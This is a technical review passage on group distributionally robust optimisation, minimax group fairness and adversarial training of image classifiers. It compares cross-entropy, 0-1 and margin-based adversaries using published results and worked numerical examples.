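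The loss in steps 3 and 5 is cross-entropy, but Sagawa and colleagues report worst-group accuracy. An engineer could switch the adversary to the 0-1 loss by changing only step 3. Drawing B2 would then raise group B's weight to 0.525, and drawing A2 would leave the weights unchanged.

In practice, the algorithm uses batches of examples and takes at most 5% longer than ordinary training. An earlier method put all the weight on the group with the highest average loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. They prove that for convex losses, the average of the models from all $T$ steps approaches the lowest worst-group loss at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. With four groups and every constant in the bound equal to 1, guaranteeing a loss within 0.01 of that minimum takes about 15 million steps. The proof requires both players to use the same loss and doesn't cover neural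 networks.

### When the network fits every training example

Sagawa and colleagues used three datasets with misleading cues: the bird photographs and CelebA portraits mentioned earlier, and MultiNLI. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so a model may rely on them. The smallest groups have very few examples; for instance, only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs of birds show waterbirds on land.

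With the usual settings, models trained the ordinary way classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group. Average test accuracy was high (97.3% on the birds), but worst-group test error was 40.0% on the birds, 58.9% on CelebA and 34.3% on MultiNLI. Group DRO gave about the same results. A model with zero training loss already has the lowest possible worst-group training loss, so no objective based on the training data can lower it further.

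A 0-1 adversary stops changing the group weights once the network classifies every training example correctly, because every group's error rate is then zero and step 3 multiplies each weight by 1. Cross-entropy still shifts weight toward the group with the higher loss, but only slightly. If two groups have average losses of 0.001 and 0.004, a step of size 1 moves their weights from 0.5 each to 0.49925 and 0.50075.

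Martinez Gil, Bertran and Sapiro (2024) explain in *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers* that even large differences in weight may have little effect on such a network. When a linear model can classify all its training data correctly, gradient descent on cross-entropy eventually finds the same boundary whatever the weights are, as long as none is zero. Once an example is classified correctly with a high score, its gradient shrinks exponentially as the score grows. A group with ten times the weight therefore needs scores only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ higher to balance the others, and this difference becomes negligible relative to the scores as they all keep growing.

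### Stronger regularisation and early stopping

One remedy is to stop the network from fitting every training example. Sagawa and colleagues raised the coefficient of the penalty on the squared size of the parameters from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for the birds and 0.1 for CelebA. In separate runs, they kept the usual penalty and stopped training early. The table gives worst-group test error in percent.

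| Setting | Training | Birds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty | ordinary | 78.7 | 62.2 | – |
| Strong penalty | group DRO | 15.4 | 13.3 | – |
| Early stopping | ordinary | 93.3 | 75.0 | 34.0 |
| Early stopping | group DRO | 14.0 | 11.7 | 22.3 |

Regularisation alone made the worst-group error much higher on the image datasets. Under ordinary training, a network that can't fit every example misclassifies the rare ones, because they hardly affect the average loss. Group DRO prevents this, and with early stopping it lowered average accuracy by only one to three points. A stronger regularisation penalty didn't help on MultiNLI.

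Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. In the strongly regularised bird model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 examples and 0.04 for a group of 3,000. On the bird data, the adjustment lowered worst-group error by another 5.9 points, to about 9.5%.

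The adjustment also works with error rates, but it can't replace information about the groups. If all the training losses are zero, the adjusted adversary moves weight to the smallest group, whether or not that group does worst on new data. All these experiments used a cross-entropy adversary, so they don't show whether the 0-1 loss would have done better.

### An adversary with its own data

Martinez Gil and colleagues instead base the adversary's updates on errors in held-out data, a method they call bi-level group DRO. The learner trains on cross-entropy for one pass through the training data, and the adversary then takes an exponentiated-weight step using each group's held-out error rate. A network with no training errors still makes errors on held-out data, so the adversary still has errors to use in its updates.

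They also change the learner's loss so that the network responds to the weights. With two classes, their tempered loss divides the margin of a correctly classified example by its group's weight before computing the cross-entropy. An example with a margin of 1 has a loss of about 0.28 if its group's weight is 0.9 and about 0.00005 if it is 0.1. Training therefore keeps increasing the margins of the heavily weighted group. The simplified formula in the paper's appendix swaps the cases for correct and wrong decisions, so anyone implementing the loss should follow the definition in the main text.

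The next table gives worst-group test error in percent. All runs used a weak penalty and no early stopping.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Group DRO | Held-out adversary | Held-out adversary, tempered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 33.8 | 33.2 | 16.5 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.0 | 25.5 | 21.8 | 21.9 |
| Adult | 44.1 | 24.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 |
| Skin lesions | 16.1 | 9.0 | 7.3 | 7.1 |

The held-out adversary halved the worst-group error on the bird data, roughly matching what Sagawa and colleagues achieved with strong regularisation. On Adult, it beat group DRO by no more than the variation between runs.

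One result suggests that the method is sensitive to tuning or chance. In another bird experiment, Martinez Gil and colleagues trained for an objective that weighted average error at 10% and worst-group error at 90%. The held-out adversary scored 24.9% on this objective, while the model trained only for worst-group error would have scored at most 16.5%, because average error can't exceed worst-group error.

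The comparison with group DRO changes both the adversary's loss and its data, so it can't show how much each contributes. The data probably matters more. Cross-entropy on held-out data would also distinguish the groups, since confident mistakes have a high loss, whereas a 0-1 adversary using the training data would have no signal. Running the held-out adversary once with each loss would show which matters more.

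Their convergence theorem allows the mixed losses but relies on a strong assumption. For any group weights, the learner's model must have a weighted held-out error at most $\alpha$ times the lowest possible. If it does, the final mixture's worst-group held-out error is at most $\alpha$ times the best achievable, plus a term that shrinks with the number of rounds. When the bank could change only its cut-off, minimising cross-entropy led to two errors where one was possible, so $\alpha$ would have to be at least 2. In the experiments, Martinez Gil and colleagues deployed the last model instead of the mixture.

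The bound on the sampling error depends on the size of the smallest held-out group and, as with multipliers set on validation data, doesn't grow with the size of the network. With four groups, 1,000 possible weightings and 95% confidence, the bound for the last model is 24 percentage points if the smallest group has 100 held-out examples, and 7.5 if it has 1,000. If a group has only 56 examples in total, splitting them leaves few for either player.

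### Minimax group fairness

Fairness researchers arrived at the same objective for a different reason. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) object that a model can equalise error rates by doing worse on the groups that are easy to predict, without helping anyone else. Minimising the worst-group error avoids this. If every group has the same error rate, that rate is the worst-group error, so it can't be lower than the minimum achievable. No group therefore has a higher error rate under the minimax solution than under equal rates.

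In each round of the algorithm, the learner finds the model with the lowest weighted loss, and an exponentiated-weight step then raises the weights of groups with high loss. The algorithm returns a uniform mixture of the models from all rounds. With $K$ groups, $\ln K/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds bring the mixture within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-group loss. For four groups and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this takes about 6,900 complete training runs. The groups may overlap, and the model can make decisions without group labels.

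A second version minimises the overall error while keeping every group's error below a chosen limit. This is often a better use of the data when raising the limit slightly prevents many errors elsewhere. It updates one multiplier per group, as the simpler version of the proxy-Lagrangian does. Its guarantee is very weak because the theorem requires 291,600 rounds for four groups and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

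Both guarantees assume that the learner can minimise the weighted loss exactly. This is realistic for least-squares regression but not for the 0-1 loss, so Diana and colleagues use heuristics for classification.

### Sampling from the worst group

Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020) avoid repeated training runs in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*. At each update, their program finds the group with the highest average loss on a comparison set, draws one example from that group and takes one gradient step. With the bank's present model, it would draw the example from group B.

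This resembles the method that Sagawa and colleagues found unstable, but Abernethy and colleagues analyze convex losses and return the average of all the models, which smooths out the switching between groups. The gap to the lowest worst-group loss then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. A second algorithm keeps explicit group weights and improves the rate to $1/T$, but each step requires a full pass through the data. With four groups and all constants equal to 1, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 single-example steps with the first algorithm or about 240 full passes with the second.

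In both algorithms, the adversary uses the training loss, not the error rate. On records of 101,766 hospital visits by people with diabetes, a logistic model trained with the first algorithm lowered both the loss and the error for the two oldest age groups. A small neural network also improved on its worst group, though without a guarantee. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) reports similar results for its own sampling rule and an earlier one from Abernethy and colleagues, once both are tuned.

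A group that is hard to predict can receive nearly all the updates, even if no model could do much better on it. To limit this, Abernethy and colleagues draw some examples from the whole population. Changing the probability of such a draw trades worst-group loss against average loss.

### Does the adversary's loss matter?

The cleanest comparison uses the algorithm of Diana and colleagues, which can weight groups by either cross-entropy or 0-1 loss. Abernethy and colleagues ran both versions, which differ only in the adversary's loss, and found that they generally perform very similarly. This is direct evidence, but it comes from logistic models on tabular data. Such models usually leave some training errors in every group, and their error rates and cross-entropies tend to rise and fall together. The difference could be larger when a few confident mistakes dominate one group's cross-entropy.

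*Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2023) provides weaker evidence for the 0-1 adversary. Its method, FairDRO, aims to equalise accuracy between groups within each class. The network trains on cross-entropy, while the group weights are computed from training error rates after each pass through the data. As in the formula of Hu and colleagues, the worst case under a chi-square limit is the average group loss plus a penalty on the spread of losses across groups, so penalising the spread of the groups' cross-entropies is equivalent to using a cross-entropy adversary.

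Jung and colleagues also tested that penalty. The table gives the largest accuracy gap between groups, averaged over classes, in percentage points. UTKFace contains face photographs sorted by age, and CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | UTKFace | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy spread penalty | 4.6 | 9.7 | 12.3 | failed to converge |
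| FairDRO, 0-1 adversary | 2.0 | 5.2 | 14.3 | 7.1 |

The 0-1 adversary did better on three of the four datasets. However, FairDRO also updates its weights gradually and computes them from all the training data, and both would make training more stable. Without gradual updates, FairDRO's gap on COMPAS rose only from 5.2 to 5.5, so they don't explain its lead there. On Adult, the gap rose from 2.0 to 5.8, which is larger than the gap with the cross-entropy penalty. The advantage on Adult may therefore have little to do with the adversary's loss.

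### Group DRO against balanced sampling

A much simpler method, balanced sampling, draws examples equally often from every group and never changes the weights. Group DRO already samples this way in step 1, so it reduces to balanced sampling if $q$ stays fixed at equal weights. The adversary is worth having only if it improves on balanced sampling.

For convex losses, some fixed weighting of the groups gives the minimax model, as it did for the bank's cut-off. But nobody knows the right weights before solving the minimax problem, and equal weights would give the bank a different cut-off.

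For non-convex losses, there may be no such weighting, as Sagawa and colleagues show with a small example. In a simplified version, the losses in the two groups are 0 and 1 for the first model, 1 and 0 for the second, and 0.6 and 0.6 for the third. The third has the lowest worst-group loss, but under any fixed weights one of the others has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the third. Choosing between the first two with equal probability would lower the expected loss to 0.5 in each group.

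In their experiments, balanced sampling did much better than ordinary training on the birds and CelebA datasets, and only slightly worse than group DRO. On MultiNLI it did worse than ordinary training, apparently because it overemphasized the rarest group. They tuned the penalty and the stopping time for every method.

In a later comparison by Jung and colleagues, group DRO uses a 0-1 adversary. The table gives worst-group test error in percent, followed by the accuracy gap in points.

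| Method | Adult | COMPAS | UTKFace | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced training | 23.1 / 6.8 | 49.2 / 14.5 | 39.0 / 19.4 | 38.7 / 12.2 |
| Group DRO | 21.4 / 6.2 | 42.4 / 6.7 | 39.0 / 18.2 | 30.3 / 12.6 |
| FairDRO | 24.4 / 2.0 | 46.1 / 5.2 | 34.3 / 14.3 | 37.2 / 7.1 |

Group DRO lowered worst-group error by seven to eight points on COMPAS and CivilComments, but not on UTKFace. Balanced sampling is therefore a sensible first attempt, and an adversary is worth adding if one group still has higher error on held-out data.

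FairDRO shows that the objective matters as much as the method. It can give a group with high accuracy a negative weight, which trains the model to do worse on that group. On the Adult dataset, this nearly closed the gap between groups but left the worst group with more errors than balanced training did. Diana and colleagues warn about this outcome.

Group weights also can't protect against changes within a group. If the few waterbirds photographed on land are mostly ducks, a model may do well on that group in testing and fail when gulls appear. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) extends group DRO to also account for uncertainty within each group. Under simulated shifts within minority groups, the extended method remained robust while existing robust methods consistently failed.

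### How precisely data determines the minimax model

Even with an exact solver, a minimax model fitted to a sample differs from the one fitted to the whole population. For linear models with group weights, Hu and colleagues prove that the parameter error shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-1/4}$, where $N$ is the number of examples. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate of $N^{-1/2}$.

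Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, prove faster rates for a related problem. For example, several hospitals may have labelled records while a new hospital has only unlabelled ones. The adversary mixes the original hospitals' relationships between features and labels, but the feature distribution stays fixed at the new hospital's. Ordinary group DRO mixes the feature distributions too, so it may optimize for patients the new hospital never sees.

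The model's estimated parameters often don't follow the normal distribution that standard confidence intervals assume. If the hospitals are very similar, small changes in the data can change the adversary's weights a lot. If one hospital is much harder than the rest, it gets nearly all the weight, and the estimated weights are at the edge of their allowed range. Guo and colleagues construct intervals that remain valid in both cases by repeatedly perturbing the estimated problem. Both players use cross-entropy, so the intervals are for the parameters of the model with the lowest worst-case cross-entropy, which may not be the model with the lowest worst-group error.

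## Perturbed inputs: attacking the margin and training on cross-entropy

When an adversary changes the pixels of a photograph, it usually tries to increase the cross-entropy, and the model is trained to reduce it. Robey and colleagues argue that the adversary should attack the margin instead. They are right that a cross-entropy attack can miss errors, but training against margin attacks has so far made little difference to robustness.

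### Adversarial training

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, although it climbs rather than descends. For each photograph in a batch, it starts from a random allowed change $\delta^{(0)}$ and repeats

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\left(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\, \ell_{CE}(\theta; x+\delta^{(k)}, y)\right).$$

The sign function moves every pixel up or down by $\alpha$, and $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ brings the change back into the allowed set if it falls outside. The learner then takes an ordinary gradient step on the cross-entropy of the changed photograph, treating the change as a constant.

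*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses typical settings for CIFAR-10. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the PGD attack can change each by up to 8/255, in ten steps of 2/255. Ten steps are enough to cross the whole allowed range, but each update then takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. PGD still only approximates the worst change, because finding it exactly is NP-hard.

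The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) covers alternatives such as TRADES, which trains on the cross-entropy of the original photograph plus a multiple of the largest KL divergence between the model's probabilities before and after the photograph is changed. Its attack maximises this divergence, which isn't a count of errors either.

### How a cross-entropy attack misses an error

Suppose there are ten classes and the attack can produce either of two outputs. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 0.11, one wrong class has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each, so the decision is right and the cross-entropy is 2.21. In the second, the correct class has 0.49 and a single wrong class has 0.51. This decision is wrong, but its cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore produces the first output and misses the error.

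Small changes to the same photograph could produce both outputs. Robey and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model of two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that gives its three classes the scores $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The input is $(0, -1)$, the first class is correct, and the attack may move the input a distance of up to 0.8.

| Attack maximises | Change | Scores | Decision | Cross-entropy |
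|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | 0.20, 0, 0 | right | 0.97 |
| Negative margin | (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | wrong | 0.92 |

The cross-entropy attack lowers the correct class's score as far as it can, which reduces its lead over both wrong classes equally. The margin attack lowers that score less but raises one wrong class's score above it.

This can't happen with two classes, as in the loan example, because cross-entropy then depends only on the margin and both attacks prefer the same change. With $K$ classes, a correct decision requires a probability of at least $1/K$, so cross-entropy above $\ln K$ always means an error. Cross-entropy below $\ln 2$ always means a correct decision. An exact cross-entropy attack can therefore miss an error only if the highest cross-entropy it finds is between 0.69 and 2.30 for ten classes, or between 0.69 and 6.91 for 1,000. Robey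 and colleagues write that the maximum can be arbitrarily large without an error, but that is true only if the number of classes grows too.

### Attacking each wrong class

For a wrong class $j$, the negative margin is the amount by which it outscores the correct class:

$$M_j(x+\delta) = f_j(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta).$$

The largest of these values is the margin with its sign reversed. In Robey and colleagues' Proposition 1, $j^*$ and $\delta^*$ are the wrong class and the allowed change that together maximize $M_j$. If the maximum is positive, $\delta^*$ causes an error. If it is zero or negative, no allowed change causes one, as long as the model breaks ties in favor of the correct class.

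A model makes an error when some wrong class outscores the correct one. If any allowed change causes an error, the largest negative margin is positive, so $\delta^*$ causes one too. Maximising the negative margin exactly therefore maximises the 0-1 loss for any model.

The maximum over classes has kinks, so Robey and colleagues split it into one smooth problem per wrong class. Their attack, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), has three steps:

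1. Start a separate change for each wrong class.
2. For a fixed number of steps, move each change in the direction that raises its own class's negative margin, and bring it back into the allowed set if necessary.
3. Keep the change with the largest negative margin.

BETA adversarial training, or BETA-AT, then updates the model on the cross-entropy of the changed photograph. This is the mixed arrangement again, with the negative margin used in place of the 0-1 loss. With ten classes and ten steps, the attack needs 90 gradient computations per update, versus 10 for PGD. ImageNet would require 999 attacks per photograph.

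If the attack is exact, the cross-entropy at $\delta^*$ divided by $\ln 2$ is an upper bound on the worst-case 0-1 loss. This bound is never looser than the bound from maximising cross-entropy. In the ten-class example, where the worst-case 0-1 loss is 1, the two bounds are 1.03 and 3.2 respectively.

### Testing the claim that the surrogate voids all guarantees

Robey and colleagues overlook the upper bound, described earlier, that holds whenever the attack truly maximises cross-entropy. An exact cross-entropy attack also comes within a fixed distance of the best margin attack. Write $M$ for the largest $M_j$ at a given change. Cross-entropy equals $\ln(1+\sum_{j\ne y} e^{M_j})$, so

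$$\ln(1+e^{M}) \ \le\ \ell_{CE}\ \le\ \ln\left(1+(K-1)e^{M}\right).$$

Let $M^*$ be the largest negative margin that any allowed change achieves, and $M_{CE}$ the one at the change with the highest cross-entropy. The cross-entropy attack's change has at least as high a cross-entropy as the margin attack's, so $(K-1)e^{M_{CE}} \ge e^{M^*}$, which gives

$$M_{CE} \ge M^* - \ln(K-1).$$

For ten classes, $\ln(K-1)$ is about 2.2, so an exact cross-entropy attack finds an error whenever some allowed change makes a wrong class more than nine times as probable as the correct one. It can miss only errors with smaller margins. The claim about voided guarantees is therefore wrong for exact attacks. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023) also supports the use of convex surrogates, provided that the decision threshold is well chosen.

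Neither attack is exact for neural networks, and much of the theoretical case for the margin depends on exactness. Any error an attack finds is real, whichever loss it used. But if BETA finds no error, one may still exist, and the cross-entropy at the change it found may no longer bound the worst-case error.

*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) gives an example of the problem in which three classes have scores $2x_1$, $x_1$ and $10x_2$. The input is $(1, 0)$, and the attack may move it by up to 0.3. The first class is correct and the second is the runner-up. An attack that always targets the runner-up lowers $x_1$ to 0.7, which gives scores of 1.4, 0.7 and 0, so the prediction is still correct. The cross-entropy is then 0.56, and dividing it by $\ln 2$ gives a supposed upper bound of 0.80 on the 0-1 loss. The true worst-case loss is 1,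 because raising $x_2$ to 0.3 gives the third class a score of 3, above the first class's 2.

BETA finds this error because it attacks the third class separately. A cross-entropy attack also finds it, because its gradient includes all the classes. One step of length 0.3 along this gradient raises the third class's score to about 2.7, compared with 1.7 for the correct class. A margin attack that follows only the current runner-up can therefore do worse than a cross-entropy attack.

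### Earlier margin attacks

Margin attacks are older than BETA. Carlini and Wagner used a margin loss in 2017 to attack networks that others had presented as robust, and Uesato and colleagues found in 2018 that it made attacks converge faster. A margin loss helps partly because cross-entropy's gradient nearly vanishes when the model is very confident, and a computer may round it to zero. The negative margin always has a slope of 1 in the wrong class's score and −1 in the correct class's.

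The MultiTargeted attack of 2019 already ran a separate margin attack on each wrong class. Its supporting theorem covered only linear models, and Proposition 1 extends the result to any model.

AutoAttack, from 2020, combines four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them and describes the combination as a popular benchmark:

- APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on cross-entropy.
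- A targeted version of APGD on the difference of logits ratio. This loss divides the gap between the correct class and a wrong one by another gap between scores, so multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change it.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

Robey and colleagues ran BETA on nine leading CIFAR-10 models. With 30 steps, its estimates of accuracy under attack were only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points above AutoAttack's, and it was about five times as fast. But AutoAttack's targeted component, also limited to 30 steps, did at least as well on all nine models. BETA is simple and effective, though not clearly better than the margin-type attack already in use.

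### An earlier trial of margin attacks in training

*Uncovering the Limits* tested the mixed arrangement three years before BETA-AT. The learner trained on cross-entropy, while a ten-step PGD attack used either cross-entropy or the margin. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 40-step margin attack and under a stronger attack that combined parts of AutoAttack with MultiTargeted.

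| Training data | Loss for the training attack | Weaker test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | cross-entropy | 53.9 | 50.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | margin | 54.7 | 48.8 |
| With 500,000 extra photographs | cross-entropy | 61.5 | 58.4 |
| With 500,000 extra photographs | margin | 61.5 | 55.2 |

Models trained against the margin looked at least as robust as the cross-entropy version under the weaker test, but were two to three points less robust under the stronger one. Repeated runs of the cross-entropy version varied by only about 0.2 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper attributes it to gradient masking, in which the model's gradients no longer guide attacks to the input changes that would fool it.

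This attack followed whichever wrong class was currently strongest, as in the three-class example. BETA's separate attacks may prevent the problem, but they take nine times the computation. BETA-AT's results are mixed. Its accuracy is only 0.9 points lower under APGD than under 40-step PGD when it trains with ten attack steps, but 3.9 points lower when it trains with 20.

### Reflecting the loss

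Mianjy and Arora keep cross-entropy but reflect it about the origin. With two classes and $z = y f_\theta(x+\delta)$, their attack maximises

$$\ell_-(z) = -\ln(1+e^{z}).$$

The reflected loss is always negative, so it is a lower bound on the 0-1 loss. With two classes, it is maximized by the same perturbation as cross-entropy, because both losses increase as $z$ falls. But their gradients differ. When the model is confidently right, with $z = 5$, the slope has size 0.007 for cross-entropy and 0.993 for the reflected loss.

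They tested both losses on an ordinarily trained network that separates handwritten zeros from ones. An attack limited by Euclidean distance caused errors on 0.3% of test images when it used cross-entropy and 25.6% when it used the reflected loss. Two attacks that use only the sign of the gradient caused the same number of errors with either loss, as one would expect if the size of the gradient explains the difference in the first attack.

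The reflected loss also allows a convergence theorem that covers both the attack and the training. The theorem applies to two-layer networks when a linear model can separate the classes by a margin $\gamma$ greater than the attack size $\nu$. Reaching a target error of $2\epsilon$ takes a number of training steps proportional to $1/((\gamma-\nu)^2\epsilon^2)$. An attack counts only if it makes the score wrong by at least some amount $\beta$, which can be zero for linear models. Few results for neural networks cover both attack and training, but a linear classifier could already solve the problems this theorem applies to.

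On CIFAR-10, the reflected attack targeted the most likely wrong class and did not differ significantly from ordinary PGD. With changes of up to 8/255 and 16 steps, accuracy was 48.8% under the reflected attack and 48.9% under ordinary PGD.

### BETA-AT on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks and tested both the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under attack and the last checkpoint from each run. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the best checkpoint first.

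| Training attack | Clean | 40-step PGD | 10-step BETA | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 / 83.2 | 45.9 / 39.5 | 43.6 / 40.2 | 44.4 / 42.6 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6 / 81.4 | 47.8 / 42.9 | 44.3 / 41.0 | 43.3 / 41.3 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.0 / 86.7 | 43.9 / 42.6 | 42.6 / 42.6 | 41.4 / 41.0 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 / 85.3 | 45.2 / 45.0 | 44.5 / 44.4 | 44.3 / 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 / 81.7 | 49.2 / 48.7 | 46.9 / 45.9 | 45.3 / 45.3 |

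At their best checkpoints, the networks trained with PGD and ten-step BETA are almost equally accurate under APGD, but the BETA network is 1.7 points more accurate on unchanged photographs. Increasing BETA from ten steps to twenty adds 0.9 points under APGD, but the attack then needs 18 times as many gradient computations as PGD.

The last checkpoints differ more, with ten-step BETA leading PGD training by 5.6 points under the 40-step PGD attack but only 1.5 under APGD. The last checkpoint from PGD training also does better under APGD than under 40-step PGD, which is odd because APGD should be the stronger attack. These discrepancies and the lack of error bars make the size of BETA's advantage uncertain. An engineer who already keeps the best checkpoint would gain very little from ten-step BETA.

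There seems to be no independent replication of BETA-AT. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), has a chapter on the method with the same two tables of results.

### Is the surrogate to blame for robust overfitting?

In adversarial training, test accuracy under attack often peaks and then falls, even as training accuracy under attack keeps improving. Rice and colleagues named this "robust overfitting" in 2020. In Robey and colleagues' PGD run, the fall began soon after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. There was no such fall with BETA-AT, and Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artifact of attacking with the wrong surrogate.

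Other researchers have not settled on that explanation:

- *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the problem is much milder when pixels may change by only 2/255. It explains robust overfitting through features that several classes share, and cites other work that blames wrong labels.
- *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares the best and last checkpoints and finds test images that the model still classifies correctly but no longer robustly. It suggests that the network has memorised noise in the training data, which brings the decision boundary closer to these images.
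- *PRBench* (2025) highlights a theory that the attack's maximum makes the learner's loss less smooth, which adds a term to the test error. BETA-AT also has a maximum, so it presumably has this term too.

Results with more data are the strongest evidence against the surrogate as the main cause. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and 50 million synthetic photographs. They used the last checkpoint without early stopping, and their largest model reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack. For a smaller model, extending training from 2,000 to 6,000 epochs raised accuracy from 71.3% to 72.5%, even though the attack still used a surrogate.

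BETA-AT may still reduce robust overfitting when data is scarce. Repeating the comparison on a two-class problem would test the explanation. With two classes, exact cross-entropy and margin attacks are identical, so if BETA-AT still prevented robust overfitting, the mismatch between cross-entropy and errors couldn't be the reason.

### What the leading models use

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard for changes of up to 8/255, had 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7% on unchanged photographs. Mądry and colleagues' model had 44.0% under AutoAttack. The list had no entries from after 2024, though it left out Wu and colleagues' result. The top CIFAR-100 entry, from 2023, was listed with 42.7% accuracy under attack.

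BETA-AT isn't on the CIFAR-10 list. The best ResNet-18 there trained without extra data reaches 52.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, well above the 45.3% that BETA-AT reaches under APGD, a weaker test. Other details of training therefore matter more than the attack's loss.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) trained the top model with TRADES, ten PGD steps and 300 million synthetic photographs. It used a margin attack only for testing, running 40 PGD steps on the Carlini–Wagner loss in its scaling experiments.

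Extra data has helped far more than any change to the loss. In *Uncovering the Limits*, 500,000 additional photographs raised accuracy under attack by 7.6 points. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under PGD was 57% when the model trained only on real photographs and 74% when nine in ten training images were synthetic.

Making a model robust still lowers its accuracy on unchanged photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On unchanged photographs, the CIFAR-10 models above were on average 7.6 points less accurate than their ordinary counterparts. The ten most robust models averaged 93.65%, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model.

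## When minimising an adversarial surrogate reaches the lowest adversarial error

Even if every attack found the worst change to the input and training reached the lowest possible worst-case cross-entropy, the model could still make far more errors under attack than necessary. Whether it does depends on the loss and the data. Between 2020 and 2025, researchers worked out most of the answer for classification with two classes.

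The adversarial error is the share of examples for which some allowed change to the input produces a wrong decision. The adversarial surrogate risk is the average, over examples, of the highest surrogate loss that an allowed change can produce. A loss is adversarially consistent for a data distribution if, for every sequence of models, the adversarial error approaches its minimum whenever the adversarial surrogate risk approaches its own minimum. Unless stated otherwise, the learner can use any function of the input.

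### Why single inputs no longer settle the matter

The ordinary calibration bound treats each input separately, because the score at one input does not affect the loss at another. We therefore only need to check that the best score for each probability $\eta$ of a positive label has the right sign.

If an attack can move inputs a distance of up to $\varepsilon$, the loss at an input depends on the scores throughout the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around it. Neighbouring balls overlap, so changing the score at one point can affect the loss on many examples. The label determines which score in the ball matters, because the attack moves a positive example towards the lowest score and a negative example towards the highest.

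Theorists can still study whether a surrogate is consistent when the data is concentrated at a single input, a property they call calibration. Calibration is equivalent to consistency when there is no adversary. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that calibration is still necessary for consistency when there is an adversary, but may not be sufficient.

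### The ball counterexample

Suppose both classes are equally common and uniformly distributed on the same ball, whose radius equals the attack radius $\varepsilon$. The input then carries no information about the label, so no classifier can have an adversarial error below 1/2. A classifier that accepts everyone achieves this error, because changing the input never changes its decision.

Now consider the models

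$$f_n(x) = \begin{cases} -1/n & \text{if } x \text{ is the centre of the ball} \\ \phantom{-}1/n & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every input in the ball is within $\varepsilon$ of the centre, so the attack can move any positive example to the centre, where the model classifies it as negative. The model classifies negative examples as positive everywhere except at the centre, and the attack can move a negative example away from the centre. Every example is therefore misclassified under attack, and the adversarial error is 1 for every $n$.

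The highest loss on every example is $\phi(-1/n)$, which approaches $\phi(0)$ as $n$ grows. For cross-entropy, $\phi(0) = \ln 2$, which is the lowest expected loss any model can reach when the labels are coin flips. The surrogate risk therefore approaches its minimum while the adversarial error stays at twice its minimum.

| Model | Worst-case cross-entropy | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| $f_{10}$ | 0.744 | 100% |
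| $f_{100}$ | 0.698 | 100% |
| $f_{1000}$ | 0.694 | 100% |
| Score 0 everywhere | 0.693 | 50% |

Frank gives this version of the example. In *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) use a larger attack radius and credit the idea to Meunier and colleagues. The last row shows that comparing minimisers isn't enough, because the model that scores everyone 0 minimises both risks, but models arbitrarily close to it have twice its adversarial error.

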